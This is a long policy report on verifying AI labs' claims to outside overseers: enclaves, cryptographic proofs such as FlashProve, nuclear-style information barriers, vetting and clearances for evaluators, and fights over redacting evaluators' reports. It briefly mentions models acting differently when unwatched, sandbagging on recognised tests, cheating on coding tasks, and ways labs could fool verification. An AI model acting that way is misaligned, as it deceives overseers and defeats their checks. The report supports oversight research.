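In secure multi-party computation, each side splits its secret into random-looking shares. The number 7, for example, could become 152 and −145, and neither share alone reveals the 7. Several computers work on the shares and combine them only at the end. They can add shares separately, but to multiply secrets they have to exchange messages, and a language model performs billions of multiplications for each token. *PUMA* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2023) took about five minutes to produce one token with a 7-billion-parameter model. Later systems are faster, but all are still far slower than an enclave.

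A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it. A lab can use one to prove that a particular set of weights produced a particular answer. The lab runs the model itself, so it sees the question.

| Method | Hides the weights from the overseer | Hides the questions from the lab | What users have to trust | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
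| Secure enclave | Yes | Yes | The chipmaker and the approved software | Less than 5% of the graphics chip's speed |
| Multi-party computation | Yes | Yes | The mathematics and, in some versions, that participants do not collude | About five minutes per token for a 7-billion-parameter model in 2023 |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Yes | No | The mathematics and the checking software | About 72 to 94 times the graphics-chip time in a late-2026 prototype |

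The enclave figure comes from Trask and colleagues. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) measured a delay of just under 1% for a 32-billion-parameter model with long inputs, in an unaudited prototype.

### FlashProve

The last figure in the table comes from FlashProve, which Anthropic released in early November 2026 after building it with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. The lab publishes a fingerprint of its weights and then attaches a proof to each answer. Anyone with the fingerprint, the question and the answer can check the proof without seeing the weights. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) lists evaluators among the intended users, since they could confirm that the model they tested is the one the public gets.

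Anthropic tested FlashProve on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, a public model with 400 billion parameters. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), one H100 chip can produce proofs for about 110 tokens a second. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is about 19 MB, and an ordinary processor can check it in about 20 seconds.

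FlashProve's speed is a large improvement. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, a summary of a research workshop, producing such proofs has historically been many orders of magnitude slower than running the model. Infobae reports that an earlier system, VerInf, needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same Llama model. FlashProve would need about nine seconds at 110 tokens a second. Attestable, a start-up, claims similar speeds on a different model with a 16,000-token window, but noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* notes that Attestable labels its results as alpha, and the company has not published its code.

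An overseer would not need a proof for every answer. Suppose a lab secretly used another model for 1% of its answers, and an overseer picked 300 answers at random and demanded proofs. The chance of catching at least one substitution would be:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

Checking 300 proofs at 17 seconds each would take 85 minutes. If overseers selected one answer in 1,000, the proofs would add roughly 7% to 9% to the graphics-chip time, measured the same way as Anthropic's figures. The lab must not know which answers it will have to prove until it has given them.

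FlashProve cannot do this for a real service yet. It handles at most 1,024 tokens, a few pages of text, and supports only models that use part of their network for each token. It also proves a version of the model that calculates with whole numbers, while ordinary services use decimals and round differently. *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* (Ticong, eWeek) reports that none of 192 ordinary answers matched the whole-number version's first choice at every token. An honest lab would therefore fail an exact check unless it changed how it ran the model. A looser check would accept the differences but prove less.

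The proof also reveals the model's architecture, and Anthropic warns that the time needed to produce it might reveal something about the weights. Labs that withhold their architecture even from embedded evaluators are unlikely to accept this.

### Information barriers and nuclear warheads

Arms-control researchers worked on a similar problem for decades. If two states agree to dismantle nuclear warheads, inspectors must confirm that each object is a real warhead and not an empty case. But the radiation that would prove this also reveals how the warhead is built. An information barrier gives the inspector an agreed answer while hiding the data behind it. For a warhead, this could be a radiation detector in a sealed box that shows only a green or red light.

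Britain and Norway began working on this together in 2007. In a 2009 exercise in Norway, they swapped roles. Norway played the state with nuclear weapons, and British inspectors followed the dismantlement of a mock warhead that contained a radioactive cobalt source in place of the real material. A second exercise, in Britain in 2010, focused on how a host can let inspectors into sensitive buildings. The two countries also developed an information barrier jointly, because an inspector would fear that a box built by the host had a hidden switch to turn the light green, and the host would fear that a box built by the inspectors had a hidden memory that stored the measurements.

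A common solution is to build several identical boxes from simple parts, and let the inspector choose one to use and another to take apart. Nobody can inspect an AI chip with tens of billions of transistors this way, so an overseer who relies on an enclave has to trust the manufacturer about much of what is inside.

In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (*Nature*, 2014), Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed a method that avoids recording the secret at all. The inspector fires neutrons through the object at a set of detectors, where each neutron that registers leaves a bubble. Before the test, the host secretly loads each detector with enough bubbles that a genuine warhead would bring every detector to the same total.

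Suppose this number is 1,000, and a genuine warhead would produce 300 bubbles at one spot. The host loads the detector at that spot with 700. If the object is genuine, the inspector counts about 1,000 bubbles there and at every other spot, and learns nothing about the design. A fake that produced 400 bubbles there would give a total of 1,100. Random variation in the count is about √1,000, or 32, so a difference of 100 would be unlikely to occur by chance.

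A host could try to cheat by loading the detectors to suit a fake. To guard against this, the host prepares two sets of detectors, and the inspector then decides at random which set to use on the object and which on a reference warhead known to be genuine. A host who has loaded one set to suit the fake and the other to suit the genuine warhead has a 50% chance of being caught in each round. After five rounds, the chance of escaping detection is 1 in 32, or about 3%.

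The 2014 paper relied on simulations. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues tested the principle on metal cubes in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016). The method shows only that two objects match, so inspectors still need a genuine warhead for comparison. They could get one by choosing a deployed missile and taking a warhead from it.

### Where these protections fail

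An overseer who tests a model in an enclave has the same difficulty with the reference. Attestation shows which program ran, but a lab could load a weaker model than the one it uses. A fingerprint of the weights helps detect such a swap. Tinfoil (2026), which sells enclave-based AI services, divides a model's files into blocks, hashes them, and combines the hashes until a single one represents the whole model. Anyone can repeat this calculation if the weights are public, but if they are secret, the overseer can only confirm that two fingerprints match. The lab would then have to prove that the deployed model has the same fingerprint as the tested one, and even that would not show that the lab has no other model.

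The approved program can also cause problems. In the 2024 pilot, researchers could include third-party software packages, which a reviewer would have to read or trust. Evaluators also tend to change their tests after seeing the first answers. At the pilot's pace, approving 20 rounds of changes would take about nine hours of meetings. The two sides could let the evaluator change the questions, but not the scoring method, without a new review.

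Even a single number can leak information. Suppose a dishonest evaluator got a program approved that hid part of the weights in a 64-bit score. Each run would leak 8 bytes, so leaking a terabyte would take 125 billion runs, or about 4,000 years at one run a second. But a single run could reveal whether the lab had used a particular design, because a yes or no takes only one bit. Scores can also leak information about the evaluator's test to the lab. If a lab can submit slightly different models and see each score, it can gradually fit its model to questions it has never read.

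Keeping the evaluator's questions private from the lab makes the lab less secure. If the evaluator can read the model's full answers, the lab can't tell whether someone is using a version without safeguards to plan an attack. A program that releases only scores would prevent such misuse, but the evaluator then couldn't read a strange answer and follow it up.

The hardware can also fail. In 2025 academic researchers broke several enclave products from major chipmakers, and in some cases could forge attestations. Some of these attacks needed physical access to the machine, which is a serious obstacle for a distant hacker but not for a lab that owns the data centre. The surrounding software has weaknesses too. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes 28 issues in an enclave-based AI service run by Meta, eight of them severe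 enough that an attacker could have bypassed the privacy protections.

A lab and an overseer who distrust each other should therefore keep the machine in a place that neither controls alone. This again requires the guards and technicians of the guarded room, although they now protect a computer and do not have to watch the auditor.

### Questions that still need people

These tools suit questions that both sides can write down in advance and a computer can answer. They can show how a model scored on a secret test, and may soon show whether the tested model is the one the public uses. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes how states might use them to check that the other side evaluates the risks of powerful models before deploying them widely. *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that researchers are also trying to extend zero-knowledge proofs to cover the amount of computation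 used in training.

Secure enclaves and proofs cannot establish whether a test was any good, whether the model held back because it recognised the test, or why staff ignored a warning. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack had to notice that transcripts were missing before they could ask for them, and no one could have programmed that request in advance.

Human reviewers could still use proofs in their work. For example, a future proof might confirm part of the secret compute estimate that METR used in its review of Anthropic's sabotage report, without revealing the rest. But people would first have to work out that the estimate mattered.

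## Security clearances and vetting of overseers

Secure enclaves and proofs reduce how much a lab and an overseer must trust each other, but most oversight still depends on people, and someone has to decide which people to trust. Governments have made this decision about their own staff and contractors for decades.

A security clearance is a government's decision that it can trust a person with classified information up to a given level. Information is classified if a government has formally restricted it because its release would harm national security. Before a person with a clearance can read a document, whoever controls it must also decide that the person needs it for their work. Under this rule, called need-to-know, a Top Secret clearance does not entitle a nuclear engineer to see the names of spies in Moscow.

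An employer's background check is simpler. The employer confirms a person's identity, past jobs and perhaps criminal record, usually without access to intelligence files. Britain requires a check like this, the Baseline Personnel Security Standard (BPSS), for everyone with access to government assets, but the official guidance, *National security vetting*, states that it is not a formal clearance. A confidentiality agreement is a promise not to disclose information, which a court may enforce. It gives the signer a reason to keep the information secret, but it is not evidence that they will.

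### American and British levels

The United States has three levels of classification: Confidential, Secret and Top Secret. Some intelligence, known as sensitive compartmented information (SCI), is also kept in separate compartments that require further approval to access. A "TS/SCI" clearance covers both Top Secret information and SCI. The Department of Energy has its own clearances, called L and Q, for information about nuclear weapons.

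Britain classifies information as OFFICIAL, SECRET or TOP SECRET. Its main levels of vetting outside aviation are:

| Level | Typical access | Main checks | Formal review |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPSS (not a clearance) | OFFICIAL | Identity, right to work, employment history, unspent convictions | None set centrally |
| Counter Terrorist Check (CTC) | Material useful to terrorists, work near public figures at risk | The above, a questionnaire, all convictions, MI5 records | After 10 years, or 5 for some contractors |
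| Security Check (SC) | Regular access to SECRET, occasional supervised access to TOP SECRET | The above, credit and financial history | After 10 years, or 7 for some contractors |
| Developed Vetting (DV) | Regular access to TOP SECRET | The above, a full review of finances, a detailed interview, interviews with referees | After 7 years |

Enhanced versions of SC and DV exist for a small number of posts.

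American applicants fill in a long questionnaire about their homes, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and criminal record. For a Top Secret clearance, investigators also interview the applicant and people who know them. Officials then weigh the results against 13 guidelines on topics such as foreign influence, money problems and past handling of secrets. Britain has no set criteria for passing or failing, according to the Institute for Government's *Government security vetting*. The assessor considers how open the applicant has been as well as what they have done, because someone hiding a debt is easier to blackmail than someone who has admitted it.

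### How long a clearance takes

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) carries out most American background investigations. ClearanceJobs reported from a 2026 meeting between the agency and industry that a first Top Secret clearance for a contractor's employee takes an average of 243 days, with 20 days to start the case, 97 for the investigation and 126 for the decision. A Secret clearance takes an average of 197 days. These averages cover every case, while older official figures were lower because they left out the slowest 10%.

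For the executive branch as a whole, the target is 75 days for the highest-risk posts. The fastest 90% of these cases took 148 days in early 2026, according to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report*, in which the Performance Accountability Council tracks the government's vetting reforms. The council estimates in its *Supplemental Metrics* that about 80% of people can start work before the final decision, but it has data from only about half of the agencies. Permission to start work also does not necessarily include permission to read classified material.

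British figures are harder to find. The Institute for Government says DV can take more than six months. The Home Office's *How long will it take to process my security clearance application?* says 75% of clearances take no more than 38 calendar days, but does not break this figure down by level. According to Parallel Parliament's *Vetting* (2025), an MP asked in November 2025 for the average time at each level, and the minister replied that the vetting service was meeting its targets and that the government did not otherwise comment on security matters.

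These delays would rule out much of the oversight that took place in 2026. Apollo Research spent four months at OpenAI, which is less time than an uncleared member of its team could expect to wait for a Top Secret clearance, and incident investigators usually need to start within days. Overseers would have to obtain clearances in advance, or labs would have to choose from people who already had them, many of whom are former officials and defence contractors. Transferring an existing clearance is much quicker, and takes about two days within the Department of War (the Pentagon).

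The number of overseers is not the obstacle, because a few dozen AI evaluators would make no visible difference to the British service's caseload. It received an average of 164,700 CTC and SC cases and 17,900 DV cases a year from 2018–19, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the performance of UK Security Vetting* (2023).

### Continuous vetting

The United States used to reinvestigate clearance holders every few years, so a person could run up serious debts in between without anyone noticing. Under continuous vetting, computers regularly check criminal, financial and other records and alert security staff to anything new. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency stopped offering periodic reinvestigations, with a few exceptions, at the end of June 2026. Its continuous vetting programme covers roughly 984,000 contractor employees, about a quarter of everyone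 enrolled.

People still have to investigate the alerts. The number awaiting a full investigation rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in one quarter of 2026, and contractors complained to DCSA that an unresolved alert could stop an employee from moving to a new project. The Performance Accountability Council rated its own progress on managing risk as "poor", partly because improvements to continuous vetting were late. Its two documents for the quarter give different figures for DCSA's total backlog, 121,000 and 152,000 cases, possibly because they count different things. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, has recommended a process for checking whether agencies' clearance data are reliable.

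Britain relies more on the holder and their manager. People with DV or an enhanced SC clearance complete a security appraisal form every year, and their manager fills in part of it, according to *United Kingdom Security Vetting existing clearance holders*. An evaluator who works inside a lab for months may rarely see their own manager, so someone would have to decide who fills in the manager's part. If the lab filled it in, it would have a say in whether its overseer kept the clearance.

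### What a clearance opens at an AI lab

Most of a lab's secrets are not classified. Its weights, training methods and customer data belong to the company or its customers, and American classification rules cover only information that the government owns, produces or controls. A lab can therefore show its weights to an overseer who has no clearance, and a Top Secret clearance does not give an overseer the right to see them. Anthropic, for example, did not need a government's permission to bring in the six METR staff.

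Nuclear weapons are an exception, because the Atomic Energy Act restricts information about their design from the moment it exists, whoever writes it down. In principle, this could include a model's answer to a question about warheads.

An overseer may need a clearance to use classified test material. To judge whether a model has given a correct and dangerous answer about a warhead, a tester has to know the correct answer. Tests of hacking ability may draw on weaknesses that an intelligence agency has found and does not want to reveal.

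Government threat information is also often classified. An auditor might conclude that a lab could withstand a typical state attack, while intelligence officers know that a particular foreign agency has already recruited one of the lab's contractors. Without a clearance, the auditor would get only a vague warning from the government, or none.

The third reason for clearances, which is less often discussed, is that an evaluator without one cannot see what the military does with a model on a classified network, however much access the lab gives. In spring 2026 the Pentagon agreed with seven AI companies to run their systems on its classified networks, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access*. Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the Pentagon over limits on military use of its models, was not among them. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's scenario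 of a head of government who replaces soldiers with loyal AI systems would probably unfold on those networks rather than on the lab's own computers.

### The nuclear tests of Claude

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that maintains America's nuclear weapons, has done the best-documented classified testing of a frontier model. In April 2024, its experts began red-teaming Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet (trying to make it misbehave). Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024).

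After a year of tests, the NNSA listed signs that distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* explains that the agency wrote the list at a classification level that allowed it to be shared with Anthropic's team. The company used the list to build a classifier, a program that labels conversations as they happen. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported that the classifier was 96% accurate in testing. According to *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership*, Anthropic has since used it on real conversations and planned to share the approach with other developers through an industry body.

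This arrangement let each side keep its most sensitive knowledge to itself. The NNSA did not have to explain how to build a bomb, and Anthropic's engineers did not have to work among nuclear secrets. It suited the problem because experts could reduce what they knew to a list of warning signs. This would be harder with a finding such as "this model behaves differently when it believes no one is watching", because the lab needs to see the transcripts to fix the fault.

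The process was also slow. Claude 3 Sonnet was already public when the tests began, and the classifier arrived more than a year later. People without a clearance have to take much of the result on trust, since they can't check whether the list of signs is complete or how the tests went.

### Vetting at the government institutes

CAISI extended this model of testing on 5 May 2026 by signing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic from 2024. The Trump administration had pledged in July 2025 to work with companies on vetting models for national security risks. ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* reports that the new agreements support testing in classified settings, with evaluators from several agencies.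 CAISI told Reuters that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and that developers often supplied versions with weaker safeguards. That total does not separate classified tests from ordinary ones.

When CAISI advertised for experts to assess models' hacking abilities, it accepted only applicants who already held a TS/SCI clearance, because the job needs immediate access to classified intelligence. CAISI advertised the job under a fast-track hiring power meant for occupations in which NIST has a severe shortage of candidates. Requiring a clearance makes that shortage worse, but a new employee who had to wait eight months for one could not do the job in the meantime. NIST required US citizenship for a CAISI research scientist post in December 2025.

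The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) sets its vetting requirements by role. Some posts need no vetting, and the institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical work, according to AISI's *Careers*. The Counter-Terrorist Check (CTC) and Security Check (SC) usually require at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and Developed Vetting (DV) at least ten. A researcher who moved to London last year could therefore test models for the institute, but would probably not have access to TOP SECRET material until the mid-2030s. This approach gives the institute a wider choice of staff, but it must divide its work so that uncleared researchers can contribute without seeing classified material.

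### Cleared people who leaked

Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in 1985. He passed two polygraph tests, and the FBI did not arrest him until 1994, even though he had bought a $540,000 house in cash on a government salary. His finances, which vetting is supposed to examine, showed the warning signs.

Edward Snowden, a contractor at the National Security Agency, gave journalists a large collection of secret files in 2013 because, he said, he wanted the public to know about mass surveillance. Vetting is designed to find people with debts, foreign ties or something to hide, and is much worse at predicting who will come to believe their employer is doing wrong. Snowden's work on the agency's computers also gave him access to far more than he needed, so the leak was partly due to how the agency applied need-to-know.

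Jack Teixeira, a computer technician in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, posted classified documents in online chat groups in 2022 and 2023, apparently to impress his friends. His superiors had caught him taking notes on intelligence he had no reason to read, but some failed to report it. A better background investigation in 2021 would not have been a substitute for a report from the people who worked with him.

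These cases show that a clearance doesn't guarantee that its holder will keep secrets, but they reveal little about how often vetting fails. Roughly four million people are in DCSA's continuous vetting programme, and the famous leakers are only the ones who were caught. Nobody has compared similar groups of vetted and unvetted people with access to the same secrets, so the effect of vetting on the rate of leaks is unknown. Its likely benefits also leave no trace. For example, a spy may never apply for fear that an investigator would find them out.

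Of the six leak paths, vetting mainly helps against deliberate leaks and coercion. It does very little against accidents, break-ins or inference. It also doesn't make overseers independent of the lab. For example, Huawei employed the government-cleared staff at Britain's centre for examining its equipment.

### The arithmetic of catching spies

Even a fairly accurate test produces mostly false alarms when spies are rare. The US National Academies illustrated this in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) with an agency that has 10,000 employees, of whom 10 are spies. The test in the example catches 80% of spies and wrongly flags about 16% of everyone else. This is probably better than real polygraph screening achieves. The results are:

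Spies flagged: 10 × 0.80 = 8

Innocent people flagged: 9,990 × 0.16 ≈ 1,598

The agency would have to investigate about 1,606 people to find 8 of the 10 spies, or about 200 people for each spy found. If it set a higher bar for flagging someone, as in the academies' second version, the test would flag about 40 people but catch only 2 of the 10 spies.

For a small team of overseers, the same error rate causes a different problem. If all six members of a team are innocent, the chance that the test flags at least one of them is:

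1 − 0.84⁶ ≈ 65%

If one evaluator in 1,000 is a spy, as in the academies' example, a team of six contains a spy about 0.6% of the time. A lab or government that rejected every flagged person would therefore disrupt most honest teams to guard against the rare team that contains a spy. It would also have a convenient excuse to remove a particular person, because it could cite a failed test without further explanation. The polygraph is only one part of American vetting, and many clearances do not require it, but any other sign of untrustworthiness would also flag mostly honest people unless it is very accurate. Debts and foreign relatives, for instance, are much more common than spying.

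It makes sense to use such signs to decide whom to look at more closely, and to rely on controls that don't require anyone to identify the spy. A limit on outgoing data protects the weights from all six overseers, whichever of them is dishonest.

### The theft of the vetting files

Vetting creates sensitive records that also need protection. In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management, which then held the files for most American background investigations, disclosed that hackers had stolen records on 21.5 million people. About 19.7 million had applied for an investigation, and most of the rest were their spouses or partners. The hackers also took 5.6 million sets of fingerprints. American officials blamed hackers linked to China.

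Clearance applicants had disclosed their debts, drug use, mental health treatment and foreign contacts because the government needed to know how someone might pressure them. A foreign intelligence service could use the same answers to choose its targets. The theft of these records therefore also put people at risk who would never have leaked anything.

Vetting AI overseers can increase the risk of coercion it is meant to reduce. Few people have deep access to several frontier labs, so a file on each of them would be valuable to a foreign state. Whoever vets overseers should collect only the information the job requires and delete it afterwards, or at least keep it separate from the systems that show which lab each overseer works at.

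### Who chooses the overseers

A government that grants clearances can also refuse or withdraw them. If overseers need a clearance, the government can choose who oversees the labs without announcing it.

In 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission revoked the clearance of J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led the laboratory that built the first atomic bomb. As an adviser to the commission, he had opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. The commission cited his past associations and his character, and revoked the clearance a day before it was due to expire. In 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death, the Energy Secretary annulled the decision because the process had been unfair.

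More recently, in April 2025, President Trump withdrew the clearance of Chris Krebs, the former head of America's civilian cybersecurity agency, who had contradicted his claims that fraud decided the 2020 election. The order also suspended the clearances of people at organisations associated with Krebs, including his employer, the security company SentinelOne. If an AI evaluator depended on cleared staff, a president could threaten the whole organisation because of one critic.

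American courts offer overseers limited protection if they are denied a clearance. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that clearance decisions are at the executive's discretion, and judges have rarely examined their merits since. The Director of National Intelligence, whom the president appoints, sets clearance policy for everyone with access to the most sensitive information.

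Foreigners are at a disadvantage even if nobody abuses the system. The United States grants clearances almost exclusively to its own citizens, which would exclude many AI researchers who work there and most experts the EU might appoint. Some of this is hard to avoid, because investigators cannot easily check a person's past in a hostile country. But a citizenship rule also excludes people who have no stake in American politics and might be more willing to report something that would embarrass the US government.

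Secrecy around the tests makes it harder to notice any of this. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* reported that the White House discussed a framework for assessing models' hacking risks with OpenAI and Anthropic but did not plan to publish the details. Its columnist defended the decision, arguing that the tests could help the government prepare its own cyber operations. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration later withheld key documents about its voluntary testing framework from the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project, despite an agreement reached after a lawsuit. There are good reasons to keep the test questions secret, but they don't justify hiding which kinds of people may ask them.

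The simplest remedy is to require clearances only for the work that needs them. In a team of six, two cleared members could handle classified tests while the other four read training records and interview staff. The government could then block only part of an assessment by withholding clearances. The two cleared members still could not tell their colleagues everything they had found, so their conclusions would carry less weight in the team's discussions.

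An independent appeal would help people whom a government had unfairly refused clearance. In Britain, an applicant can ask for an internal review and then go to the Security Vetting Appeals Panel. But appeals take time, and an evaluator gains little from winning one after the assessment has finished. Outsiders also have difficulty telling whether refusals follow a pattern. When an MP asked in April 2026 how many people had failed Developed Vetting in the previous year, the minister responded by describing how the vetting service works with "risk owners" in each department, according to Parallel Parliament's *Cabinet Office* (2026). In another answer that day, he declined to release detailed performance data.

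Having several bodies issue clearances could make it harder to exclude an overseer. American agencies already make many of their own clearance decisions, but they follow a common policy, and an order from the president binds them all. A body in another country is a better safeguard. Microsoft has signed agreements with both CAISI and the UK institute, so someone the US government rejected might still examine the company's models from London, though they would not see American classified material unless the United States agreed to share it.

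Another option is to rely on elected politicians, who often need no clearance. Britain does not vet ministers or most MPs, on the principle that voters choose them, not officials, although it does vet members of Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee. Members of the US Congress do not need clearances either. A legislative committee can therefore question a lab or an agency against the executive's wishes. However, its members seldom have the expertise to evaluate a model, and the staff who could help them do need clearances.

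Private vetting suits most lab secrets better because they are not classified. METR already checks its own staff, and a lab and an evaluator could agree on an outside firm to examine conflicts of interest, finances and work history. The firm could not search intelligence records, so it would be more likely to miss a trained spy. It might also skip required steps. The US Justice Department accused USIS, the contractor that had checked Snowden's background, of skipping required quality reviews in at least 665,000 investigations, and the company settled the case in 2015.

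Private vetting also leaves open who makes the final decision on each overseer. If the lab does, it gains the same power over its overseers that a government has over cleared staff, with even less need to justify a refusal. The lab could instead object in writing and let a third party decide within a few days, much as the European Commission decides when a provider objects to one of the Commission's experts.

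## Confidentiality agreements, redactions and the right to publish

A lab that accepts an overseer usually signs a contract with them about what they may disclose. The lab can use this contract to keep a finding from the public, even after giving the overseer access to its records.

### Four powers over a report

Suppose an evaluator finds that a lab's new model cheats on 12% of programming tasks and traces the cheating to an unpublished training method. A contract could give the lab up to four powers over the disclosure of these findings.

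A duty of confidentiality stops the evaluator from telling anyone certain facts, such as how the training method works. It covers conversations as well as reports, and usually continues after the work ends. A right to review the draft lets the lab read the report and comment on it before publication. The lab might show that a quarter of the supposed cheating came from faulty tests, which would bring the cheating figure down to 9%. A right to redact lets the lab remove parts of the report, such as the name of the method or the cheating figure. A veto lets the lab stop the report from being published.

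A lab can often block publication without a formal veto. If a contract treats everything the evaluator learns inside the lab as confidential and requires the lab's consent to publish confidential information, the lab can block almost any finding. Reuters saw a contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Technology companies put similar terms in most of their contracts, so the clause is not a sign of bad faith. But an evaluator is of little use unless it has a duty to inform the public, which an ordinary supplier does not have.

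The right to review a draft also gives the lab more influence than it seems to. A lab with no deadline for its comments can delay a report until few people are still interested. Even prompt comments can change how a report reads. METR and Redwood Research edited the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report on the Hugging Face attack after feedback from OpenAI, which also redacted non-public information. The two nonprofits told readers that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. However, they also acknowledged that their own worry about deterring developers from calling in outsiders after serious incidents had shaped their decisions while drafting, editing and redacting.

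### The negotiations of October 2026

In September 2026, Dario Amodei wrote that external evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Within days, OpenAI agreed that assessors should have "editorial independence". Evaluators set out their own minimum conditions in a public letter the same month. According to Reuters, the letter calls for independent control of findings, broad access to the labs and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers have signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton.

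In private, both companies offered less than they promised publicly. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, because they feared that findings could reveal trade secrets. By 8 October, one person said, Anthropic's position had shifted in its talks with some evaluators.

Anthropic replied that this account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that returning evaluators controlled their methods, criteria and conclusions and decided what to publish, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. Its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

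Reuters relied on unnamed sources, who may have had an interest in the outcome, but the companies' replies contradict them less than they first appear to. Anthropic confirmed that it wanted approval rights over some evaluators. OpenAI denied wanting to approve whole reports, but a company that can remove important passages does not need that power. Neither company denied having asked for more a week earlier.

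METR published its own proposal on 14 October. It asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Under these terms, a lab could keep its secrets as long as readers knew roughly what was missing. Anthropic announced its new arrangements the next day.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's lowest access tier is for narrow investigations, and evaluators in it need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, after publishing a pilot review of the previous one. Evaluators in the second tier get more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic may redact their reports, but the evaluators may challenge the redactions in public. METR, the only evaluator in the third tier, has similar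 publication rights and access close to an employee's, as Reuters reported.

Requiring the company's approval to publish is easiest to defend in biology, where a list of the dangerous questions a model answered correctly could help an attacker. But a right to redact would be enough to remove that list. Approval also gives Anthropic power over the evaluator's opinion, even though publishing that opinion would harm no one except perhaps Anthropic. The company justifies this power by the need to establish a working relationship, and says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after the review, so a new evaluator has to win the company's trust before it can criticise the company freely.

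In the third tier, Anthropic can require METR to remove information only if it falls into narrow categories defined in advance, according to Infobae. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two general reasons for not publishing everything about the company's safety work: some information could help malicious actors, and some, such as information about computing power or training, is commercially sensitive. Commercial sensitivity could cover much of what an evaluator needs to explain a risk, so METR's freedom to publish depends on how narrowly the contract defines the categories.

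METR may also say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed. It could write that Anthropic had deleted a figure on the reliability of its monitoring, that the figure would not help a rival, and that readers would worry more if they saw it. Anthropic then has to consider whether such a complaint would embarrass it more than the redacted information would.

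METR commented on Anthropic's redactions before these terms existed. METR (2025) found the redactions in Anthropic's first sabotage report justified on balance and accurately marked. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on Claude Opus 4.6, again compared the unredacted text with the public version. Such comments are useful because METR has seen the redacted text. But readers cannot check them, and METR has admitted that its wish for good relations with companies made it slow to contest redactions in its *Frontier Risk Report*.

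A right to comment on redactions also does not cover facts that a lab never put in its report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) reviews an Anthropic report for which the company did not ask for comment on specific redactions. The report nevertheless relied heavily on non-public material, including internal tests of AI research ability and a staff survey. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave this material out. A lab can avoid disputes over redactions by writing a summary instead, so an evaluator would also need the right to comment on omissions.

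### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The hardest case so far came on 5 November 2026 with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines whether Anthropic's models are speeding up the development of their successors. If they are, dangerous abilities could appear with little warning.

METR worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. Anthropic supplied test scores for unreleased models, data on training and computing power, staff surveys and its own analyses. METR conducted about 15 interviews with key employees and met frequently with two of the Anthropic researchers who knew most about the question. The interviews covered a wide range of subjects but excluded some particularly sensitive ones, and Anthropic withheld relevant information in a few cases.

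METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models on a combined index of tests had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. Most of the staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. They attributed most of the current speed-up to AI, with considerable uncertainty, and found no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months.

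Anthropic let METR publish these conclusions but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the full report METR submitted ran to about 100 pages. Anthropic cut the analysis of bottlenecks and the detailed description of the data METR had seen. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but noted that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

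The loss affects some conclusions much more than others. Readers can see the estimate of 1.9 and its uncertainty, and compare it with the scores of public models, but they can do little to check the claim about bottlenecks, which matters most for what happens next. METR acknowledged that its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information. An outside expert cannot tell which details changed that view, or whether METR misunderstood one of them. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and METR concluded that the public had to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal.

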